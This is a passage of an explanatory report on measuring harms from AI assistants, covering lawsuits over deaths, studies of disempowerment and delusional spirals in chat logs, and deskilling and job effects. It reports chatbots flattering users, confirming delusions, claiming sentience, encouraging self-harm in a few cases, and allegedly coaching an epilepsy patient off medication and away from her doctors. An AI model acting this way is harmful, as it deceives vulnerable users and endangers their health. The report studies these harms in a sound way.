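The remaining five questions, such as whether a placebo produced the same reaction, score 0 in both cases. A total of 5 is "probable" and a total of 2 is "possible". The difference comes entirely from whether the boy had earlier problems, which the Habibs deny in their case and OpenAI asserts in Adam Raine's. The score therefore depends on facts that the two sides are likely to dispute. It also depends on which harm is graded. By OpenAI's account, Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, so grading those thoughts instead of his death lowers the score below zero, to "doubtful".

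Chat logs have one advantage over drug records, since we can compare the advice with what the person did. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing her seizure medication. Her parents allege that it gave her a daily schedule for going from 400 milligrams to nothing in about 25 days. She took her last dose around February 10 and died about two days later of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. A test after her death found the drug at about a fifth of the minimum usual therapeutic level.

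Doctors can use the dates, the blood test and the symptoms she described as the dose fell to judge whether stopping the drug caused the death, but they can't be certain, because epilepsy can also kill people who take their medication. Judging whether ChatGPT caused her to stop requires the chat log. If the schedule in the log matches the doses she took, that would be much stronger evidence than timing alone, though she might have found another way to taper without ChatGPT. No court has ruled on her parents' claims.

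### Responsibility when the user chose freely

Some people think a user's choice to act makes the user responsible for the resulting harm, even if a different reply would have prevented it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in 1959 that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the causal chain. We don't blame a library when a reader misuses a chemistry book, and OpenAI makes a similar argument about the Florida shooting. Holding developers responsible for everything users do with an answer would also push them to refuse more questions, including from people a good answer would help.

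In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman adds an objection based on free speech. The judge in Garcia's case allowed product claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but excluded claims about the ideas the characters expressed. Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical" because we can't describe what is wrong with a chatbot's design without describing what it says. He is probably right that the line is blurry. For example, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its user believes is a design choice, but it is visible only in what the chatbot says.

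The argument from free choice is strongest for well-informed adults, but many of these cases involve children or people with delusions. A person who is losing touch with reality isn't making an informed choice, and in some cases the alleged harm is that the chatbot made their judgement worse. Developers can also foresee the general problem without knowing which users are at risk. OpenAI, for example, has estimated how common distress is among its users.

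A library is also a poor comparison for an assistant that gives personal advice. When a patient freely follows a doctor's bad advice, few people think the patient's choice excuses the doctor, because advice is meant to influence what people do. Wan's neurologist told the *New York Times* that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Such a warning matters somewhat when the user is a competent adult, but it matters less if, as her parents allege, the same assistant encouraged her not to tell her doctors about the taper.

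Responsibility can also be shared. In many American states, a jury can find a user 60% at fault and a company 40%, and reduce the damages accordingly. Car law is also a useful precedent. Since the late 1960s, American courts have held carmakers liable for designs that make injuries worse, such as by making a survivable crash fatal, even when the driver caused the crash by speeding.

Under that approach, Wan's parents would have to show that a safer design was available and would have made a difference. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published model rules treat reproducing copyrighted text as a firm limit that users can't override, but give less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. This may show that OpenAI could have built a stricter limit on medical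 advice. It is harder to show that Wan would have kept taking her medication if ChatGPT had refused to help. But she expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times, which suggests that a clear warning might have changed her mind.

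## Harm concentrated in a small group of users

Many of the people in these lawsuits were unusually vulnerable, including teenagers, people losing touch with reality and a woman with severe epilepsy. If AI assistants mostly harm people like them, we could accurately measure a low harm rate for all users and still know very little about the harm to those most at risk.

### What an average hides

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and most of them have a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm each year. A small group, 0.1% of users, faces 100 times that risk. Then an update makes the assistant more agreeable, which doubles the small group's risk and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

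| | Users | Cases before | Cases after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 99.9 million | 999 | 999 |
| High-risk group | 100,000 | 100 | 200 |
| All users | 100 million | 1,099 | 1,199 |

The overall rate rises by only 9%. If the update also cut everyone else's cases by 10%, or 100 cases, the overall rate wouldn't change.

Doubling the high-risk group's risk raises the overall rate by 9% because the group accounted for 9% of cases before the update (100 of 1,099), and doubling its risk adds that many cases again. If the group faced 1,000 times the normal risk, it would account for half of all cases, and doubling its risk would raise the overall rate by 50%. So the average is most misleading when a group is very small and its risk is high but not extreme.

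The change is also easier to detect within the group. The overall rise from 1,099 to 1,199 is only about twice the typical chance variation between two counts of that size, so an analyst might dismiss it. The group's rise from 100 to 200 is almost six times the typical chance variation for its counts.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that people were losing control of their own beliefs and decisions, which they call disempowerment. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

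- Reality distortion, where the assistant may leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgment distortion, where the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion, where the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a breakup message that the assistant wrote.

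A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. In tests, this step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as the user's vulnerability or emotional attachment to the AI. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so the researchers didn't have to read private messages.

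More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard, because on a four-level scale a model that rated everything "mild" would be more than one level off only for severe cases.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and below 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

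These are mostly measures of potential harm. If an assistant tells a man that his neighbour is spying on him, the conversation has potential for reality distortion whether or not he believes it. Sharma and colleagues counted the harm as actualised only if the conversation contained evidence of it, such as the user describing acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018%.

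The researchers looked for actualised harm in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not give the share of severe cases that led to harm. The 0.048% is probably also too low, because users who still believe in the plot have no reason to report a mistake, and those who regret sending a message may never return to say so.

The study can't show how concentrated the harm is among users. Privacy restrictions limited the analysis to single conversations, so the 1,140 severe cases could have come from 1,140 people or from 50 people who returned every day.

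### Higher ratings and a rising trend

Claude users can rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs that users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. Those signs often included regret.

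Developers use human preferences to train their models. A model trained to maximise approval could learn to confirm delusions, and average satisfaction would go up. Sharma and colleagues tested one model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training, and found that selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Training with this scoring model may be better than training on raw user ratings, but it didn't reliably discourage disempowering answers.

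Distortion potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. That was shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. People also had more conversations about sensitive topics, but the rates rose within those topics too.

The people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 users rate a conversation each month, 500 of them to complain about errors, and 20 of the 1,000 conversations show distortion, a rate of 2%. If a better model halves the complaints, only 750 conversations are rated, and the same 20 raise the rate to 2.7%. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their problems. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, and rated conversations are a poor sample of ordinary use.

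### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a randomised trial on loneliness, one form of vulnerability. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They sent more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day.

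Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. However, the researchers randomised the kind of use but not the amount, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

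*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that neuroticism, social network size and problematic use predicted loneliness, while usage did not directly predict it. This suggests that hours of use may be a poor way to identify people at risk, since the same hours could be a hobby for one person and a replacement for friends for another.

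The trial was also too small to measure rare, severe harm well. If 0.1% of users are at high risk, we would expect about one among the 981 participants, with a 37% chance of none. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the trial measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. With about 109 people in each of the nine combinations of voice and topic, one person going from the lowest score to the highest would raise the group's average by less than 0.03.

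### Chat logs from people who developed delusions

The opposite approach starts with people who came to harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. All 19 showed signs of delusion, so the study can describe their conversations but can't estimate how often chatbots cause delusions.

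The chatbots were sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with the user, in at least 70% of their messages, and they claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%, or about seven. Seven cases are too few to noticeably change an average over all 391,562 messages.

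The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was 82, so a few very long conversations must account for much of the total. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. It is unclear whether romance kept people talking or people who talked for longer were more likely to fall in love.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by replaying 589 conversation excerpts from 18 such users. The model being tested wrote its own reply to each user message, which another model then judged. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations.

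Much of that improvement comes from the researchers choosing excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any new reply would look better. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%. The drop from there to 15.6% is a fairer measure of progress. Newer models weren't always better, and Grok 4.20 still showed delusional behaviour in about 70% of its replies.

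The test probably understates the failure rate in long conversations, since most excerpts had no more than 20 messages. When the researchers added the preceding 350 messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

### How agreement builds on itself

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these delusions arise when a vulnerable user interacts with a chatbot that agrees too readily and makes things up. The user suggests an odd idea, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot also supports. In the Claude study, most conversations with potential for reality distortion escalated, which fits this pattern.

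A chatbot that agrees with everything could quickly convince a user of a false belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that he has discovered faster-than-light travel, which is odds of 1 to 99. He believes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong, so he doubles his odds each time it agrees. After ten agreements the odds are 1,024 to 99, and he is 91% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not he was right, its replies were not evidence, and he should still think the chance is 1%.

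A user whose only mistake is trusting the chatbot may still form false beliefs after that mistake is corrected. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes simulations in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false beliefs. Warning users about sycophancy reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts didn't eliminate it either, presumably because the chatbot could still choose true facts that favoured the user's idea.

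In this example, each reply might look harmless on its own. *AI Psychosis* (2026) similarly found that delusion-related language grew over repeated exchanges in which individual replies could be benign. A developer that grades one reply at a time could therefore find no serious failure in a conversation that left a man convinced he had broken the laws of physics.

A user's delusions can also make a chatbot miss ordinary signs of danger. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared simulated conversations in which users were equally distressed but only some were delusional. When users were not delusional, every model failed on safety in fewer than 6% of conversations. When they were, smaller open-source models often stopped intervening. Between 73% and 81% of these models' sympathetic replies to delusional users were unsafe, compared with 28% to 38% of those to users who were only distressed. A test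 without delusional users would have rated all the models as similarly safe.

### Evidence that harm is less concentrated

Some studies don't find the worst chatbot behaviour among vulnerable users. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play with AI companions, found that risky exchanges were most common among the healthiest users (24.1%) and less common among those with anxiety, mild distress or several problems (6.0% to 11.8%). *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion apps with simulated users in crisis. The apps produced harmful content in 30% to 100% of trials for nearly every type of user, although each combination of user, app and stage of crisis had only ten trials.

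These results measure what the chatbot wrote, and the same text can affect people very differently. Violence was the most common risky category in *Beyond Her*, and a healthy adult can probably enjoy a violent story without being harmed. Harm can therefore be concentrated in a small group even if risky content is spread across many users. But if companion apps behave badly with everyone, their developers should fix the apps for everyone instead of looking for vulnerable users.

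How concentrated harm appears also depends on whether we count by topic, conversation or person. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, found that about the same share of replies raised a concern in each major type of conversation, but that risk was heavily concentrated in a small share of conversations. A developer that divided use only by topic would have missed this concentration.

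### Subgroups, percentiles and people

One solution is to break results down by type of user as well as by task, and publish a separate rate for each group at risk, such as teenagers or people with a history of psychosis. Studies of high-risk groups can also be much smaller. Among people at 100 times the normal risk of suicide, detecting a doubling of the rate over a year would take about 1,600 people in each arm of a study, compared with 170,000 among people at normal risk.

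But it is hard to know in advance who belongs in the high-risk group. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Of these, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, so a list of people already diagnosed with psychosis would have missed most of them. A broader list of everyone who had taken psychiatric medication would have included 25 of the 28, but also 16 of the 17 psychosis patients whose chatbot use was harmless.

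The 0.013% and the Danish count of 38 patients are both probably too low because doctors in the Danish hospital system, PsyPost reports, don't routinely ask about chatbots. If they did, researchers could compare patients who use chatbots with those who don't.

Developers could also measure harm to the worst-affected users without deciding beforehand who is vulnerable. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 users get one poor reply a year and the other user gets 100. If that user's total rises to 200, the average across all users rises from 1.10 to 1.20. The median stays at one, and so does the 99th percentile, the number that 99% of users don't exceed. The change is obvious only in the average for the worst-affected 0.1%, which doubles.

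Percentiles of harm per user are useful for harms that can happen to one person many times, such as poor replies or nights of lost sleep. They don't work for deaths, because almost every percentile would be zero. Some users will also be in the worst 0.1% by chance, so analysts should choose the group from one month's conversations and measure its harm in the next month.

Either approach requires following people over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article, argues that a minority of users drift towards delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that safety tests should measure that path as well as where it ends. Following users would also show whether the same people are in distress from week to week.

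### Finding vulnerable users without spying on them

To track vulnerable users, a developer would have to infer and record facts about their mental health from private conversations. If 0.1% of users are at high risk, a classifier as accurate as the one in the earlier example about suicidal planning would wrongly flag about 11 people for each one it correctly identified. The wrongly flagged people might get worse service, and a leak could expose everyone who was flagged.

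Removing names isn't enough to anonymise a long conversation. Moore, Mock and colleagues limited most of their test to 20 messages partly because they couldn't reliably anonymise longer excerpts. They did not release the longer ones, where the chatbots did worst, so outside researchers can't check one of the study's most important results.

A developer can measure concentration without identifying anyone. Software could count the flagged conversations for each account, discard the account names and publish only the distribution, such as the share of flagged conversations that came from the top 0.1% of accounts. That figure would have answered the question the Claude study left open. The method still requires linking each person's conversations, which some users would object to, but nobody would have to read them.

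Researchers can ask people for consent to study what happened to them. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial agreed to let researchers analyse their individual data. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records. But people having a delusion, especially one about being watched, may be the least likely to consent.

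## Slow and population-wide harms that no single conversation shows

When an assistant harms a vulnerable user, someone who reads the conversation can often see what went wrong. Other harms could be invisible in any log. Doctors might slowly lose a skill, companies might hire fewer beginners, or millions of people might start writing in the same way. Incident databases mostly miss such harms because they are biased toward sudden, dramatic events.

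### Why these harms escape counting

The effect of each conversation may be tiny. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, 10% of them discuss it with an AI assistant, and the assistant raises support for one side by 1 percentage point among those users. That side gains 10,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points of the total. This could decide a close referendum, but about 99 in every 100 users would have voted the same way without the assistant, and nobody can identify the conversations that changed the other votes.

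A persuasion experiment like those described earlier could detect the 1-point effect with about 39,000 people in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.1-point effect on the country, pollsters would have to question about 3.9 million people before the campaign and another 3.9 million after it, and they still couldn't tell whether the AI was responsible.

Harm can also take years to appear. A doctor who has come to rely on AI may miss a precancerous growth even if every answer the AI gave was correct, and the patient may develop cancer long after the hospital has replaced the software.

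AI can harm people who never use it. A graduate may fail to find a first job because employers have automated the work, even if she has never opened ChatGPT. Comparing users with non-users misses this kind of harm. Suppose 100 in every 10,000 people had some problem before AI arrived, and AI has since raised the figure to 130 among users and, indirectly, to 120 among non-users. Comparing the two groups today shows 10 extra cases per 10,000 users. If 30% of people use AI, that is 3 extra cases per 10,000 people overall. The true increase is (0.3 × 30) + (0.7 × 20) = 23 per 10,000, so the comparison misses 20 of every 23 extra cases.

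Comparing today with the time before AI would reveal all 23, but only if nothing else had changed since. Most of the disputes below are about whether that condition holds.

### Lost skill in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspected polyps on the screen. Hospitals commonly judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a precancerous type of polyp.

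In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The drop of 6 points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. The review found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI.

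A developer that checked only the colonoscopies done with its software would have missed the drop. If it had compared colonoscopies with and without the software after the change, it could even have mistaken the drop for a benefit. For example, if doctors had found adenomas in 25% of patients when they used the software, the software would have seemed to add 2.6 points to the 22.4% they found without it. But the doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had the software.

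Critics doubt that AI caused the whole drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Doctors doing 74% more colonoscopies may have been tired or rushed. The seasons and the mix of patients also changed, and three months on each side is too short to show whether detection was already falling.

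Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger in centres with higher initial detection rates, which they took as a sign that even skilled doctors are affected. But chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three. Chance can't easily explain a drop in the average, though, unless most of the centres happened to do unusually well at the same time.

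A Norwegian trial reached a more reassuring result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
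|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may differ because the loss of skill is temporary: the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when they did worse without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. This is only modestly comforting, since hospitals that buy the software will probably keep using it.

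The trial also can't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Trainees normally improve with practice, so if these doctors were no better after more than a year, they may have learned less than they would have without AI.

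Some lost skills hardly matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The loss matters more when the AI is sometimes unavailable, or when people need the skill to notice the AI's mistakes, as doctors do. Colonoscopy is an unusually easy case to study because hospitals already record what each doctor finds, while nobody keeps a similar record of how well programmers or students work without an assistant.

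### Entry-level work

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who use records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups according to how many of their tasks AI could help with, and tracked employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had kept pace, employment in the exposed occupations would have been 1.10 times its starting level, but it was only 0.89 times:

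gap = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 19%

The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's data on its own users, people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. Because the people affected are mostly those who were never hired, no log of an employer's AI use would contain their names.

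The 19% is a gap in young people's employment between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young people who lost work. Suppose each kind of occupation employs 1,000 young people, and AI leads 100 of them to move from the more exposed kind to the less exposed kind. The totals become 900 and 1,100, a gap of 18%, although everyone still has a job. Such moves alone can't explain the ADP figures, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 2% while employment in every older group grew. But whenever young people move into the less exposed group, they widen the gap by lowering one total and raising the other.

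The main rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so companies hire people who already know the job. The two explanations are hard to separate because AI and remote work affect largely the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by exposure to each, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers are near the top of both, and electricians are near the bottom.

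One study analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in junior workers' share of hires. When the analysis includes both, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Temple University (2026) reports a similar result from the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

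The timing also supports the remote-work explanation. The economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. He thinks remote work made it easier for AI to take over office tasks, in which case the two causes can't be neatly separated.

The best test is to look at occupations exposed to AI or to remote work, but not both. Bank tellers and receptionists can't easily work from home, but AI can do much of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among jobs people can't do remotely, young people's employment still grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Remote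 work is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but how much it explains differs between the two teams' data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that their result weakens when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation. The estimated decline in the most exposed occupations halves, from 18 points to 9. Something else may have been hurting graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect.

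The national data are weaker. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large government survey, where the true gap could be zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services and differ mostly for education, health and government. ADP's sample also includes few very small companies, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to start-ups.

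According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose in 2022. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate. However, the sensitivity measure mostly captures goods-producing industries and may be a poor guide to office work.

The combined evidence suggests that AI probably accounts for some of the gap. The authors don't claim to have shown this, and 19% shouldn't be treated as an estimate of the harm.

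### Sameness of ideas and writing

Each conversation with an AI can improve one person's ideas or writing while the ideas and writing people produce collectively get worse. In a 2024 study, Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the resulting stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to each other than stories people wrote alone.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) also found that people's ideas were less varied when they brainstormed with ChatGPT. When people had to invent a toy using a fan and a brick, nine of those who used ChatGPT independently gave their toy the same name. A developer that graded each reply separately would probably have given all nine good marks.

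A company that needs only one idea to work could lose a great deal if an AI assistant leads its employees to the same few ideas. Suppose 100 employees each suggest a different product, and each product has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If an assistant raises each idea's chance of success to 8%, but the employees come up with only ten different ideas between them, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

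Real use is harder to measure. Kobak and colleagues (2025) adapted a method for estimating pandemic deaths, which compares the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They applied it to word frequencies in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. From the sudden rise of words that chatbots favour, such as "delves", they estimated that at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024 had been processed with a language model. This shows how far AI writing has spread, but not whether the research is original, because a scientist can use a chatbot's vocabulary to describe an entirely original result.

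AI may also change the language of people who write for themselves. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favors became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT wrote, while others may have picked up the words from reading and listening. If some did pick them up that way, comparing the writing of users and non-users would understate how much AI has changed language.

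It is debatable how much of this is harm. Scientists who write in a second language may be glad to sound like everyone else, and readers may find standard prose easier to follow. But some groups may lose more than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the US to write about their own cultures, and AI suggestions pushed the Indian participants towards American styles.

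Sameness might also be fairly easy to fix. In earlier work, two of the toy study's researchers found that better prompts made a model's ideas much more varied. But few people have a reason to use such prompts, because each already has a good idea and can't see the other 99.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions would have less reason to care what people want. For example, a government that gets most of its money from a few AI companies could more easily ignore a general strike. People would also have fewer ways to object, because much of their influence depends on taking part in society.

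No single event in this process could go into an incident database. A company that automates its invoices and a minister who asks an assistant to summarise a report may both be making sensible decisions, and the systems may work exactly as intended.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest how society might begin to lose control. People working with AI will probably compete with people working without it before AI competes with people directly. If those who use AI tend to hand over their judgement but still win because they are faster, more of the important work will reflect values that nobody chose. Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment only in individual users' conversations with Claude, and they don't claim that it shows society losing control.

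The main reply is that people can lose their jobs without losing power. Retired people don't work, yet politicians in most democracies listen closely to them. If AI systems reliably do what people ask, citizens could tax the companies that own them, share the income and use AI to defend their interests better than they can now. On this view, the real dangers are AI that disobeys and control of AI by a small group, both of which are familiar problems.

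Kulveit and colleagues would answer that even with obedient AI, competition can push companies and countries towards outcomes that none of them wants. Retired people also live in societies that still depend on other people's work. The disagreement is largely about whether political rights can survive when governments no longer need their citizens economically. Countries with large oil revenues are the closest precedent, and their record is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, while several oil-rich monarchies raise little tax from their citizens and give them little say in government.

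Researchers could track signs of gradual disempowerment, such as the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of tax that comes from workers. But these can change for many reasons. The entry-level gap, for example, is consistent with both gradual disempowerment and an ordinary adjustment to new technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the computer revolution ultimately led to strong growth in employment and wages.

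### Methods that can detect such harms, and how long they take

Four methods can detect harm across a population without tracing it to a conversation. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | What researchers compare | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | Places that get the AI early and places that get it later | Six months to two years | Many people can already use a rival product |
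| Interrupted time series | The trend after the AI arrives and the trend before it | At least a year on each side | Other changes at the same time |
| Repeated survey | Answers to the same questions in different years | A year or more between rounds | Can't show the cause by itself |
| Cohort | The same people, followed over time | Several years to decades | People choose how much AI they use |

A staggered rollout is the most convincing, especially if researchers decide at random who goes first. Suppose eight hospitals plan to buy the polyp software, and four randomly chosen ones get it in January while the others wait until July. By June, detection without AI has fallen from 28% to 23% in the early hospitals and from 28% to 26% in the waiting ones. The waiting hospitals show that something else, perhaps a heavier workload, accounts for 2 points of the drop:

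effect of the AI = (23 − 28) − (26 − 28) = −3 points

Choosing whole hospitals or towns instead of individuals also partly solves the problem of indirect harm, since most effects on non-users stay within the same group. But researchers then need many groups. If people in the same town tend to change together, a study of twenty towns of 10,000 people each is much closer in precision to a study of 20 people than to one of 200,000. Effects on jobs are harder to contain within a group, because companies can hire from other towns.

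Interrupted time series use existing data, as Kobak and colleagues did with abstracts. Researchers fit a trend to the data from before the AI arrived, extend it, and measure how far later data depart from it. This works best when the AI arrives suddenly and nothing else affects the outcome at the same time. In the United States, interest rates rose in March 2022, remote work was spreading, and ChatGPT arrived that November, so a change in the job market's trend could reflect any of them.

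Repeated surveys can measure skills that no employer records. The OECD's PISA tests 15-year-olds without an AI assistant every three or four years, so it could reveal a decline that chat logs would miss. Cohort studies can also show whether the people who lost a skill had used AI more in earlier years. But a cohort study that starts now would lack measurements of most participants' abilities from before they began using AI.

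Measuring these harms is slow compared with the pace of the AI industry. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI released at least six newer models by September 2026, roughly one every two months. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial began in November 2021 and was published in June 2026, and its doctors used one version of one program. Payroll data are available much sooner, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues published figures for June 2026 that August, but these data don't establish what caused the changes they record.

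A slow study can still be useful if the harm doesn't depend on the particular model. Doctors who stop practising a skill because software does it for them will probably lose it whichever version they use, and better software may give them even less reason to practise. Persuasion and job losses depend more on what the AI can do, so results from an old model may be a poor guide to the next one. The quickest way to study these may be for a developer or a large employer to introduce each new model in some places a few months before others. Researchers could then compare places with and without the new model during the delay, which might be long enough to see changes in hiring but not in careers.

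## Assurance from process, hazard analysis and capability tests

Developers must decide whether to release a model long before anyone could finish studying its effects. With or without an outcome rate, they and their regulators therefore rely on assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, expect the safety claim to include a number, such as no more than one failure in a million uses.

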